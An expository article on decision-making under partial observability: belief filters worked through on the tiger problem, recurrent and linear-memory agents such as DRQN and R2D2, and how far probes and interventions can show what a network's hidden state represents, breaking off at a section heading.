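# Recurrent and belief-embedding models for decisions under partial observability, and how far they can be interpreted

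## What must an agent remember when it cannot see the whole situation?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions from observations that only partly reveal the state of its surroundings. A robot in a building full of identical corridors faces this kind of problem, as does a card player who cannot see the opponent's hand. Researchers have studied POMDPs since the 1960s, with much of the work done in operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) helped bring the methods from that field to artificial intelligence.

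An agent that cannot see the whole situation cannot decide what to do from a single observation, so it has to carry a summary of the past from one moment to the next. Recurrent neural networks learn a summary as a by-product of learning to act. Belief-embedding models are designed to learn a representation of a probability distribution over whatever the agent cannot see, which may include who the other players are and how they play. In both cases the summary is a list of numbers inside a network, and interpreting the network means finding out what those numbers represent and how they lead to a choice. For small problems, probability theory specifies exactly what information the numbers should contain.

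### Histories and beliefs

A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations, and a starting distribution over the states. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a turns state s into state s′, and the observation function O(o | s′, a) gives the probability that the agent then observes o. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent never sees the state itself, and it aims to maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards.

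The agent must rely on its history, the full sequence of its observations and actions so far. With two possible observations at each step, twenty steps allow more than a million observation sequences. Kaelbling and colleagues consider some simpler alternatives to remembering the whole history. An agent could react to its latest observation alone, but then a robot does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same, and it can get stuck in a loop. The agent could also act as if the most probable state were the true one. This ignores how uncertain it is, and a lost robot may do better to look for a landmark than to head for the likeliest door. A POMDP has no separate category for such information-gathering actions, and their value comes from the better choices they allow later.

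What the agent needs is the belief: the posterior probability of each underlying state, given the history. The rule that updates it after each action and observation, the belief filter, follows from Bayes' theorem:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

Here b(s) is the probability that the agent gave to state s before it acted. Multiplying b(s) by T(s′ | s, a) and summing over every state s the agent might have been in gives the predicted probability of s′ before the new observation. Multiplying this prediction by O(o | s′, a) then raises the probability of states that make the observation more likely, relative to the others. Dividing by Pr(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, scales every result by the same amount so that the new probabilities add up to one.

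Kaelbling and colleagues run the filter on a row of four squares with a goal in the third. The agent can recognise the goal square when it is there, but the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays put. If the agent starts with a probability of one third on each of squares one, two and four, moves east, and does not see the goal, its belief in those squares becomes 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. Square one loses most of its share because only a failed move could leave the agent there. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. An agent on square two after the first move would probably have reached the goal on the second, so not seeing the goal makes square four more likely.

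### The tiger problem

The standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the door with the reward earns 10, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets and the tiger goes behind one of the doors at random. Researchers still use these numbers. The test environment in *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, has the same payoffs and listening accuracy.

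The belief is the probability that the tiger is on the left, and it starts at 0.50. The agent listens and hears a growl on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the transition step leaves the belief unchanged. The correction step multiplies 0.50 by 0.85 for the left and by 0.15 for the right, giving 0.425 and 0.075. Dividing 0.425 by the sum of the two gives a new belief of 0.85. After a second growl on the left, the products are 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and the same division raises the belief to about 0.97.

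The pattern is easier to see in odds, the ratio of the probability for the left to the probability for the right. Each report from the left multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and each report from the right divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so each report raises or lowers the log-odds by about 1.73. After L reports from the left and R from the right, the log-odds are (L − R) × 1.73.

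| Left reports minus right reports | Log-odds that the tiger is on the left | Belief | Expected immediate reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 3.47 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 5.20 | 0.995 | +9.4 |

The second report changes the probability much less than the first, although it provides just as much evidence. Someone looking for the probability inside a network might therefore find the log-odds instead, which also represent the belief correctly.

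The difference L − R is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the history that keeps everything needed to choose the best action. Seven reports from the left and five from the right give the agent the same belief as two from the left and none from the right. Ten reports can form 1,024 different sequences, but the difference takes only eleven values. The difference is sufficient because the tiger stays where it is while the agent listens and all reports are equally reliable. If the tiger could switch doors between reports, the transition step would pull the belief back towards 0.50 each time, so old reports would count for less than recent ones and the difference would no longer be sufficient.

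### Why the belief is enough

Suppose two agents have different histories but the same belief, meaning that they assign the same probabilities to the possible present states. What happens next depends on the past only through the present state, so both agents should expect the same rewards from any plan. A plan that is best for one is therefore best for the other.

Kaelbling and colleagues use this argument to build a new decision process whose states are beliefs. The agent observes these states fully because it can compute its own belief. The reward for an action is the average of the ordinary rewards, weighted by the belief. At even odds, opening a door is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45 and listening is worth −1. The filter supplies the transitions from one belief to the next. An optimal policy for the new process, combined with the correct filter, is optimal for the original problem. They concede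 that this looks odd, because the agent seems to collect rewards merely for believing that it is well placed. They answer that a filter built on a correct model gives each state its true probability, so the average is the agent's true expected reward. The guarantee therefore depends on the model being correct. An agent that wrongly took its hearing to be 95% accurate would, after one growl, expect to gain 4.5 by opening a door when the true expected reward is −6.5.

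*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) gives two conditions under which an agent that plans over the possible values of a summary, updated step by step, can do as well as one that plans over complete histories. Given the next action, the summary must predict the immediate reward as accurately as the complete history would, and it must predict its own next value equally well. The belief always meets both conditions, and in some problems a smaller summary does too. Suppose there were a clock behind the tiger's door that the agent never sees and that affects nothing. The full belief would include a distribution over the time on the clock, but no decision would need it. A network can therefore act perfectly without holding the whole belief, and failure to find some part of the belief in a network does not by itself mean that the network has learned badly.

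### Why agents seldom compute it

The filter requires the transition and observation probabilities. These are given in the tiger problem, but an agent that learns by trial and error does not have them. Sinha and Mahajan consider this dependence on a model one of the approach's two main limits, along with the amount of computation it requires. The model is harder to supply when there are other players, because what an opponent's move reveals about a concealed hand depends on how that opponent plays. This includes what the opponent would have done with a different hand, as Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*.

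An exact filter stores a probability for every state, so it becomes impractical when there are too many states. In Texas hold'em poker a player can hold 1,326 pairs of cards, which is manageable. In Stratego, a board game in which players conceal the identity of their pieces, Sokota and colleagues put the number of possible configurations above 10³³. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) gives about 2¹⁰¹ possibilities for the unseen cards at the start of a battle in Legends of Code and Magic, a card game designed for AI competitions. No computer can list either set. When states are continuous, such as positions on a mountainside, the sum in the filter becomes an integral that generally has no workable solution.

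The usual remedy is to sample. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) illustrates a particle filter on the tiger problem. The filter starts with a set of guesses about where the tiger is, half of them behind each door. After a growl from the left, it gives the guesses on the left a weight of 0.85 and those on the right 0.15, then draws a new set in proportion to the weights. In *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, Silver and Veness (2010) combined this kind of sampling with a search over future actions. Their method needs only a simulator that produces outcomes, not a table of probabilities. Ataraxos, the Stratego program of Sokota and colleagues, samples from a network that has learned from self-play what the concealed pieces are likely to be. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws.

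Rubin's program searches over sampled guesses about the opponent's cards, and it won more often when those samples were better. Against the reigning champion program, it won 50.5% of games when it treated every available card as equally likely to be in the opponent's deck. It won 56.6% when it based its samples on the drafting habits of another strong program, and 59.6% when it had the exact deck list.

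Even with a perfect belief, an agent must still work out how to act. When the agent can see the state, and the numbers of states, actions and time steps are all at most K, planning takes on the order of K⁴ operations. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (2026) recounts Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis's 1987 proof that exact planning under partial observability is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time, and nobody knows a fast method for all such problems. In 1998, the exact algorithm of Kaelbling and colleagues became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations.

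### Learned summaries

ByteRL, the champion that Rubin's program faced, plays without search. It uses a recurrent neural network that takes in the game step by step and chooses each move. In the strictest test of Rubin's program, where it had no knowledge of the opponent's deck, it beat ByteRL in 51.35% of 10,000 games. In this game, then, a learned summary of play so far does almost as well as explicit reasoning over sampled possibilities.

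A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, describe it by three functions: one supplies the initial vector, one updates the vector, and one turns the vector into outputs, which in a recurrent Q-network are estimates of future reward for each action. They set the update beside the belief filter:

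hidden state: hₜ = u(hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

belief: bₜ = f(bₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Both update rules take the old summary, the last action and the new observation, and return a new summary. Bayes' theorem and a model of the environment determine f, whereas u is learned in training, which adjusts the network's parameters in small steps to improve its outputs. The corrections are calculated backwards through the whole sequence. For the tiger problem, a hidden state of one number is enough: it adds 1.73 after a growl on the left, subtracts 1.73 after a growl on the right, and returns to zero after a door is opened. A trained network might learn something equivalent, but ordinary training for reward does not require its numbers to be probabilities. It could hold the log-odds, the count multiplied by minus three, or a pattern spread over a hundred numbers, and behave identically.

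Predictive state representations also summarise the past, but they do so with predictions of future observations instead of underlying states. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) call each sequence of actions and observations a test, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. Their example is a system with five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes a 1 if it resets the system when it is already at that end, and a 0 otherwise. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to produce a 1. After one or two floats the probability is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2 with more floats.

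No fixed window of recent observations is sufficient here. An agent that remembers only its last ten steps, for example, cannot tell eleven floats from thirty. A belief over the five positions is sufficient, and so are two predictions: the chance of a 1 from resetting now, and the chance of a 1 from floating once and then resetting. Updating these two predictions takes a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues proved that the linear version of this method never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP model has states. Singh, James and Rudary (2012), in *Predictive State Representations*, first presented in 2004, showed that some systems have a finite linear representation of this kind but no finite POMDP. Predictions are attractive to anyone who wants to understand a model because observations can confirm or refute them, while an underlying state may exist only in the modeller's description.

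Work on approximate information states measures how much reward an agent loses by planning with a learned or compressed summary instead of an exact one. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) places this work in the same line of research as beliefs and predictive states.

### Three questions about interpretation

Asking whether a network is interpretable can mean asking whether we can decode a quantity from it, whether it uses that quantity to choose actions, or whether we can state its decision rule. The tiger problem shows how much the answers to these questions can differ.

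Decoding concerns what information the hidden state contains. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict something, such as the belief, from the hidden state. Lambrechts and colleagues use a related measure, mutual information, which captures any statistical dependence between hidden states and beliefs. Success means that the information is there, which is easy to achieve. A network that only stored the list of growls would pass if the probe were flexible enough to do the counting.

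A network may hold this information without acting on it. Suppose an agent opens a door as soon as two growls in a row come from the same side, but its hidden state also happens to contain the difference between the counts. The first two growls agree about 75% of the time, and in those cases this agent behaves exactly like one that waits for a difference of two. If it hears left, right, right, however, the difference is only one and the probability that the tiger is on the right is 0.85, yet the agent opens the left-hand door, at an expected reward of −6.5. A probe would recover the difference from this agent without error, even though the agent does not use it to choose. An experimenter could show this with an intervention that overwrites the stored difference and leaves the rest of the hidden state alone, because the agent's behaviour would not change.

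A decision rule states which action the agent takes under which conditions, briefly enough for a person to follow. For the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues extracted one from the optimal solution: starting from even odds, the agent listens until the growls on one side outnumber those on the other by two, then opens the opposite door. When they cut the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five, because each growl then adds only 0.62 to the log-odds. A lead of five brings the belief that the tiger is on that side to about 0.96. *Convex Is Back* (2025) writes the rule as a threshold on the belief, and *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) recovers such thresholds from a planner's recorded decisions.

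Other problems may not have a rule this short. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no limit on how large an optimal plan can be for a problem of a given size, and they note that some problems with only two underlying states require counting without an upper bound. A decoded belief doesn't supply the rule either, because it describes where the tiger is likely to be but not the penalty for being mauled. Two agents can track exactly the same probability while one opens a door at 0.90 and the other waits for 0.99 because its training penalized a mauling more heavily.

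## How does a recurrent Q-network learn to act on a history?

A recurrent Q-network learns to summarise the history and to choose actions at the same time, from rewards alone. It combines Q-learning, an algorithm for learning by trial and error, with a recurrent layer that maintains the hidden state.

### Learning Q-values from experience

A Q-value is the expected discounted future reward of taking a given action now and acting well afterwards. An agent with accurate Q-values can simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning starts from rough estimates and corrects them. When the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the algorithm calculates a target:

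y = r + γ × (the highest estimated Q-value in s′)

It then moves the estimate Q(s, a) a small step towards the target y, which combines one real reward with an estimate of all later rewards. Over many updates, the estimates for earlier choices therefore come to reflect the distant rewards those choices led to.

If the agent cannot see the state, its history takes the place of s. For example, in a version of the tiger problem that ends when the agent opens a door, with a discount factor of 0.75, the agent has heard one growl on the left and listens again, for a reward of −1. We assume that the estimates for later steps are already correct. If the next growl also comes from the left, the best action is to open the right-hand door, which is worth 6.7, so the target is −1 + 0.75 × 6.7, or about 4.0. If it comes from the right, the two growls cancel out and the best action is to listen again,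 which is worth 1.2, so the target is about −0.1. The two growls agree 74.5% of the time, so the estimate settles near the weighted average of the targets, about 3.0. Bayes' theorem gives the same value, but Q-learning reaches it without calculating a probability, because the two outcomes occur in the agent's experience in the right proportions.

A video game has far too many situations for a table of Q-values. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), which Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, estimates them with a neural network instead. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared difference between target and estimate. Because the same network computes both, each correction also shifts the target, and the estimates may oscillate or diverge. Hausknecht and Stone describe DQN's main remedies in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (2015). A replay memory stores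 past steps, and training samples them at random rather than in order. A target network, which is a copy of the main network, calculates the targets. Its parameters stay fixed for 10,000 updates at a time, after which the algorithm copies in the main network's current parameters.

### Replacing stacked frames with a recurrent layer

DQN takes the last four frames of a game as its input. It needs more than one because a single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Four frames are enough for most Atari games, but not for games in which the right action depends on something that happened earlier.

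Hausknecht and Stone's deep recurrent Q-network (DRQN) receives one frame at a time. Three convolutional layers, which detect local visual patterns, turn each 84-by-84-pixel frame into a set of features. A long short-term memory (LSTM) layer combines these features with its hidden state from the previous step, using learned gates to control how much old information it keeps and how much new information it adds. A final layer converts the result into one Q-value for each action. DRQN has the same design as DQN, except that the LSTM replaces an ordinary layer of the same size.

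No single frame contains the ball's velocity, so the LSTM has to infer it from several frames. Hausknecht and Stone looked for the image sequences that most strongly activated individual LSTM units. They found units that responded to the agent missing the ball, the ball bouncing off a paddle, and the ball bouncing off a wall. These sequences show what a unit responds to, but not whether the unit affects play or whether the hidden state carries a full belief. Lambrechts and colleagues later examined the second question by measuring mutual information in networks of this kind.

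Adding memory complicates replay because a stored step makes sense only with the hidden state the network had at the time. Hausknecht and Stone tried two kinds of update. Sequential updates replay an episode from its beginning and carry the hidden state forward, so the network always has the right context. However, they train the network on long runs of related steps, which random sampling was meant to avoid. Random updates start at an arbitrary point in an episode, set the hidden state to zero and train on ten steps. They mix experience better, but make it harder to learn anything that depends on events more than ten steps apart.

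Starting from zero can also teach the network something false. Suppose a stretch begins just after two growls on the left, and the agent then opens the right-hand door, which is safe 97% of the time. With a zeroed hidden state, the network has no trace of the growls, so the update treats the result as an example of opening a door at even odds, where the true expected reward is −45. Hausknecht and Stone found that both kinds of update led to similar scores across a set of games, and they used random updates for all their reported results. Their games needed little long-term memory, so the comparison gives little evidence about problems in which an early observation matters much later.

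### Flickering Pong and ordinary games

Hausknecht and Stone chose games that are all fully observable from four frames, so they had to create partial observability. In Flickering Pong, the screen goes black with probability 0.5 at each step. A player must estimate the ball's position and velocity from the remaining frames, sometimes across several black frames in a row. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's. DRQN averaged 12.1 and DQN averaged −9.9, so DRQN usually won and DQN usually lost.

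Pong was an exception. The table gives average scores for all the games Hausknecht and Stone report, with normal and flickering screens.

| Game | DRQN, normal | DQN, normal | DRQN, flickering | DQN, flickering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,020 | 1,070 | 1,032 | 1,010 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Bowling | 62 | 72 | 65.5 | 57.3 |
| Centipede | 3,534 | 3,653 | 4,319 | 5,268 |
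| Chopper Command | 2,070 | 1,460 | 1,330 | 1,450 |
| Double Dunk | −2 | −10 | −14 | −16.2 |
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Ice Hockey | −4.4 | −3.5 | −5.4 | −4.2 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 | −9.9 |

On normal screens, DRQN did significantly better on Frostbite and significantly worse on Beam Rider, and no other differences were statistically significant. Its lead on Frostbite came from learning to get past the first level reliably. Memory is unlikely to explain that lead, because four frames already reveal the game's state and the lead vanished when the screen flickered. With flickering screens, DRQN did significantly better on Pong and significantly worse on Beam Rider.

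One objection to DRQN is that stacking more frames does the same job. A DQN with ten frames as input has access to the same stretch of history as a DRQN that trains over ten steps. Hausknecht and Stone accept this, and conclude that recurrence brings "no systematic benefit" over stacking. But they claim that DRQN copes better when the quality of observations changes after training. They tested the best networks trained on normal screens on flickering ones. Both kinds lost much of their score, but DRQN kept a larger share than DQN at every level of flicker. Conversely, a DRQN trained on Flickering Pong improved steadily as more frames became visible, and played almost perfectly when it could see all of them.

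On Hausknecht and Stone's hardware, recurrence also made the backward pass used in training about three times as slow, but the forward pass from screen to Q-values more than three times as fast. The backward pass took 77.3 milliseconds for a DRQN unrolled over ten steps and 26.7 for a ten-frame DQN, while the forward pass took 2.5 milliseconds for DRQN and 9.0 for DQN. Combining a stack of four frames with an LSTM did not raise scores.

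### Completing the history

The belief filter uses the agent's last action as well as its new observation, but DRQN receives only observations, so its input leaves out half of the history. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2017), in *On Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, added the actions in a network they call ADRQN, for action-specific DRQN. Joining an 18-number code for the action to 3,136 visual features worked badly, which they attribute to the difference in size. They therefore used a small trainable layer to expand the action code to 512 numbers before joining it to the features and passing both to the LSTM.

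With normal screens this made little difference. With half the frames hidden, ADRQN scored 7.0 on Pong and 2,002.5 on Frostbite, against 1.6 and 673.5 for the DRQN trained for comparison. It also led clearly on Chopper Command, but on Asteroids and Double Dunk it was roughly level with an earlier network that received actions and observations separately. The comparison DRQN's 1.6 on Pong is far below the 12.1 that Hausknecht and Stone reported for a DRQN on the same game, so part of any such gap may come from differences in how the networks were built and trained.

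Zhu and colleagues also address the argument that past actions are redundant because an agent with a fixed, deterministic policy can work them out from its complete sequence of observations. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that always opens a door at a lead of two can tell from the growls alone when it did so and when to reset its count. Zhu and colleagues reply that recurrent training cuts the history short, so the agent cannot recover its actions from the fragment that remains. The argument also fails during learning because the policy and the network keep changing and the agent explores by taking some actions at random, so the observations do not determine which actions it took.

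Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), developed an agent called R2D2, which quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games. To avoid starting from a zeroed hidden state, a replay memory can store the hidden state that the network had at each point in an episode. But training keeps changing the network, so an old hidden state may no longer mean what it did when it was stored, a problem Kapturowski and colleagues call staleness. *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) describes the remedy associated with R2D2. Each stored sequence comes with a saved hidden state and a preceding stretch of history, called the burn-in. The current network runs through the burn-in first to update its hidden state, and only the steps after it contribute to training. In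 the earlier tiger example, a burn-in that included the two growls would remove the false lesson about opening a door at even odds.

The burn-in may matter more than the saved hidden state. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) describes a successor to R2D2 that learns partly from expert demonstrations. The agent starts each sequence with a hidden state of zero, uses the first 40 steps as burn-in and trains on the next 40. Also saving old hidden states did not improve its performance.

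### Recurrent actor-critic agents

Q-learning picks the best action by comparing the Q-values of all possible actions, which is impossible when actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint. Actor-critic methods instead use one network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, which learns to output actions for which those estimates are high. Giving both networks a recurrent layer extends the method to partially observable problems.

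For years, papers proposing specialised methods reported that recurrent agents of this general kind did poorly as baselines. Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, traced much of this to poor implementation. Their tuned recurrent agents did better than the specialised methods in 18 of 21 environments, all taken from the papers that introduced those methods. The tasks included simulated robots with hidden velocities, changes in friction and delayed rewards. In two of the exceptions, which involved directing simulated robots with many joints, a method that explicitly infers the unseen task did better.

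Ni and colleagues then changed one design choice at a time. When the actor and critic shared a recurrent layer, the agent failed to learn even simple tasks, probably because the critic's training signal overwhelmed the actor's, but it learned when they had separate layers. Adding past rewards to the input raised the score on one walking task from 982 to 1,345. On a four-legged robot that observed positions but not velocities, switching to a different actor-critic algorithm raised the score from 311 to 2,124. The choice between an LSTM and a simpler layer, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), usually made little difference. The best length of training sequence depended on the task. Shortening it from 64 steps to 5 doubled the score on one task, while lengthening it to 400 helped on another.

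These results make it hard to credit a high score to memory alone. Ni and colleagues also trained "oracle" agents that could see the full state, and the recurrent agents often beat them. Seeing the full state cannot lower the best achievable score, and Ni and colleagues attribute the result to settings that they had tuned for the recurrent agents and then reused for the oracles.

### When a linear memory can hold the belief

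LSTMs and GRUs update their hidden states with nonlinear rules. Many newer memories use a linear rule, which multiplies the old hidden state by a matrix and adds a term computed from the new input. These memories train faster because a computer can process many time steps in parallel. They also perform well on partially observable tasks, which is puzzling because the Bayesian filter is nonlinear. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) explains part of this success by working with logarithms of probabilities.

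The derivation starts from the belief filter without its final division, so that the numbers need not add up to one. Let w(s) be the logarithm of the number for state s, which Zhao and colleagues call a logit. Leaving actions aside for the moment, the filter becomes:

w′(s′) = log O(o | s′) + log Σₛ T(s′ | s) exp(w(s))

Softmax turns the logits back into the belief by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The update adds a term for the new observation. Its only nonlinear part is the logarithm of a sum, which appears because several earlier states might have led to s′.

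Now suppose that transitions are deterministic and that no two states lead to the same next state. Each s′ then has exactly one predecessor, p, with T(s′ | p) = 1, and every other term in the sum is zero. The logarithm and the exponential cancel:

w′(s′) = w(p) + log O(o | s′)

This rule is linear in the old logits. At each step, the memory moves each state's logit to the position of the state that follows it, then adds a number that depends on the observation. Softmax always recovers the exact belief from these logits, so they are a sufficient statistic.

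In the tiger problem, listening doesn't move the tiger, so each logit stays in place. Both start at log 0.5, or −0.69. A growl on the left adds log 0.85 = −0.16 to the left logit and log 0.15 = −1.90 to the right, giving −0.86 and −2.59. They differ by 1.73, the log-odds from one growl, and softmax turns them into the belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left. If the tiger always changed doors after a growl, the network would only need to swap the two logits before adding the next pair of numbers.

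When several states lead to the same next state, the sum has more than one term and the cancellation fails. Zhao and colleagues prove that a linear memory can still reproduce the logits if the transitions are deterministic and do not depend on actions. In that case, states merge only during a fixed number of early steps, and later transitions just permute the remaining states, so an encoder that receives the time step and a few recent observations can correct for the merging. They note that ordinary networks do not usually have such an encoder, and they leave open how well a standard one could approximate it.

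For problems with actions, their exact result covers cases in which every action only rearranges the states. The matrix that updates the memory must then depend on the action. The result doesn't cover opening a door in the tiger problem, which puts the tiger behind a random door, but the same kind of memory still works. After the door is opened, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door whatever the agent believed before, so the update for this action can multiply the old logits by zero.

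Exactness breaks down when transitions are only nearly deterministic. Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.05 after each growl. A memory that keeps adding evidence becomes far too confident. Twenty growls on the left would bring its log-odds to 34.7, and it would then take twenty on the right to return to even odds. In the exact filter, the chance of a switch limits the log-odds carried forward from old reports to log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. A linear rule cannot impose a limit of this kind, but it can forget at a steady rate. Zhao and colleagues' adaptive logit filter does so:

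new logits = (1 − δ) × rearranged old logits + δ × log-likelihoods of the observation

A small δ reduces noise by averaging over many observations, while a large one reacts faster when the state changes unexpectedly. Zhao and colleagues analyse how often the state with the highest logit is wrong. Let ε be the scale of random departures from deterministic transitions. If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/log(1/ε), and the observations are informative enough to tell the states apart over time, the long-run error is at most of order ε log(1/ε). The exact filter's error shrinks at the same rate. Ignoring the constant factor, this bound is 0.15 when ε is 0.05 and 0.007 when ε is 0.001.

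This guarantee covers only the most likely state, but decisions can also depend on the probabilities. If the switching tiger growls on the left many times in a row, the exact belief that it is there approaches 0.989, and opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of about +8.8. The adaptive filter's log-odds are a weighted average of the individual reports, so they never exceed 1.73, and softmax converts them to a probability of at most 0.85. An agent that treated 0.85 as its true belief would calculate an expected reward of −6.5 for opening the door and keep listening. A trained policy could learn a different threshold for the filter's numbers, but anyone who decoded them as probabilities would underestimate the agent's evidence.

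Zhao and colleagues tested their filters in RingWorld, a game with twelve positions on a ring. The agent observes which of four beacons is strongest and tries to stay in the goal positions and avoid traps. Each move has a 0.05 probability of slipping and a 0.05 probability of overshooting. Policies trained on the exact belief scored highest. The exact logits contain the same information, but policies trained on them learned slowly and unreliably because, without the final division, the logits become ever more negative. The adaptive filter's logits stay within bounds, and policies that used them quickly reached high scores. Two linear memories learned from scratch did worse than both the adaptive filter and the exact belief.

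The theorems show that a suitable linear memory exists, but they don't show that training will find it. The memory needs one number for every underlying state, so it can't be used for a game like Stratego, which has too many states. The theorems also give no guarantee when transitions are moderately random. Zhao and colleagues point out that when transitions are very random, an agent may learn little about the present from the past anyway, but in many problems transitions are only moderately random.

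### Comparing memories by performance

The main alternative to a recurrent memory is a transformer, which keeps records of past steps and calculates at each decision how much weight to give each one. Transformers dominate language modelling but not reinforcement learning. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) studies agents that must pursue new goals without further training. On a simulated walker with flickering observations, replacing the agent's GRU with a transformer or a linear state-space model lowered its performance in every case. All three models had their hidden state limited to 1,024 numbers.

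Rankings can change when an agent runs for longer than in training. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, trained agents on two tasks of up to 500 steps and tested them for 4,000. In one task, the agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a key and a door. In the other, it must reach goals in a maze without knowing which way each action will move it. Their own design, recurrent summary memory, is a transformer that keeps up to 32 recent steps in full and rewrites a short summary of everything earlier.

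| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors opened, first 500 steps | Doors opened, last 500 steps | Maze goals reached, last 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent summary | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Transformer with full history | 24.6 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |

The three were close on the door task at first, but over the long run the GRU did much better than the full-history transformer, with a memory thousands of times smaller. The transformer may have declined partly because the histories were much longer than any in its training. When the maze changed during the run, the GRU again did much better, reaching 16.1 goals per 500 steps on the fourth maze, compared with 0.4 for the transformer.

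Scores alone can hide what a memory contributes. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) shows this with games that come in fully and partially observable versions. Comparing an agent's scores on the two versions measures how much it loses by having to infer the state. The paper also compares agents with and without memory on the fully observable version, where memory is unnecessary. All seven memory architectures tested, including a transformer, a GRU and several linear memories, did worse there than an agent without memory. Two of them had almost identical scores on the partially observable games, 0.469 and 0.471, because one was clearly better at inferring the state but its memory also did more harm to learning.

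Wang, He and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to each past frame would alter the current Q-values. Frames from the first two-thirds of an episode had a substantial effect in every architecture and every game, including the fully observable games, where only the latest frame should matter. The networks had learned to respond to information that a belief filter would discard. Adding noise to a single frame could also change an agent's actions many steps later. This fragility limits the robustness that Hausknecht and Stone reported, which concerned blank frames and was relative to DQN.

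In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave the recurrent units random weights, froze those weights, and trained only the layers around them. They tested a GRU and a linear recurrent unit (LRU), which multiplies each component of its hidden state by a fixed number at every step. The closer these numbers are to one in magnitude, the longer the LRU retains an input. A component multiplied by 0.99 keeps about 8% of an input after 256 steps, while one multiplied by 0.999 keeps about 77%.

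In a recall test, the agent saw one cue and had to report it after a delay. The trained LRU was perfect at delays of up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU up to 256, and both GRUs up to 128. Across 18 settings of simple partially observable games, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 and the trained one 0.458, but the frozen GRU reached only 89% of the trained GRU's score. On simulated robots, the frozen LRU reached 95% of the trained LRU's score, and the frozen GRU reached 92% of the trained GRU's.

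Training still mattered. When Wang, He and Jin also froze the layers that process each recurrent unit's output, the frozen LRU's score on the simple games fell from 0.464 to 0.392. They cite earlier work in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at tasks that required counting. In many tasks, however, random recurrent weights preserve enough of the history for later layers to learn good decisions from it. Finding information about the past in a hidden state therefore does not show that the recurrent layer learned to store it.

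## How can a network be trained to represent a belief explicitly?

Training a recurrent Q-network does not specify what its hidden state should represent. Designers who want it to represent a belief can build the belief filter into the network's architecture, train the memory to predict future observations, or train an encoder network to produce an approximate posterior in place of the exact one. An explicit belief may raise the agent's score and may also make the agent easier to understand, but many papers test only the score.

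### Building the filter into the network

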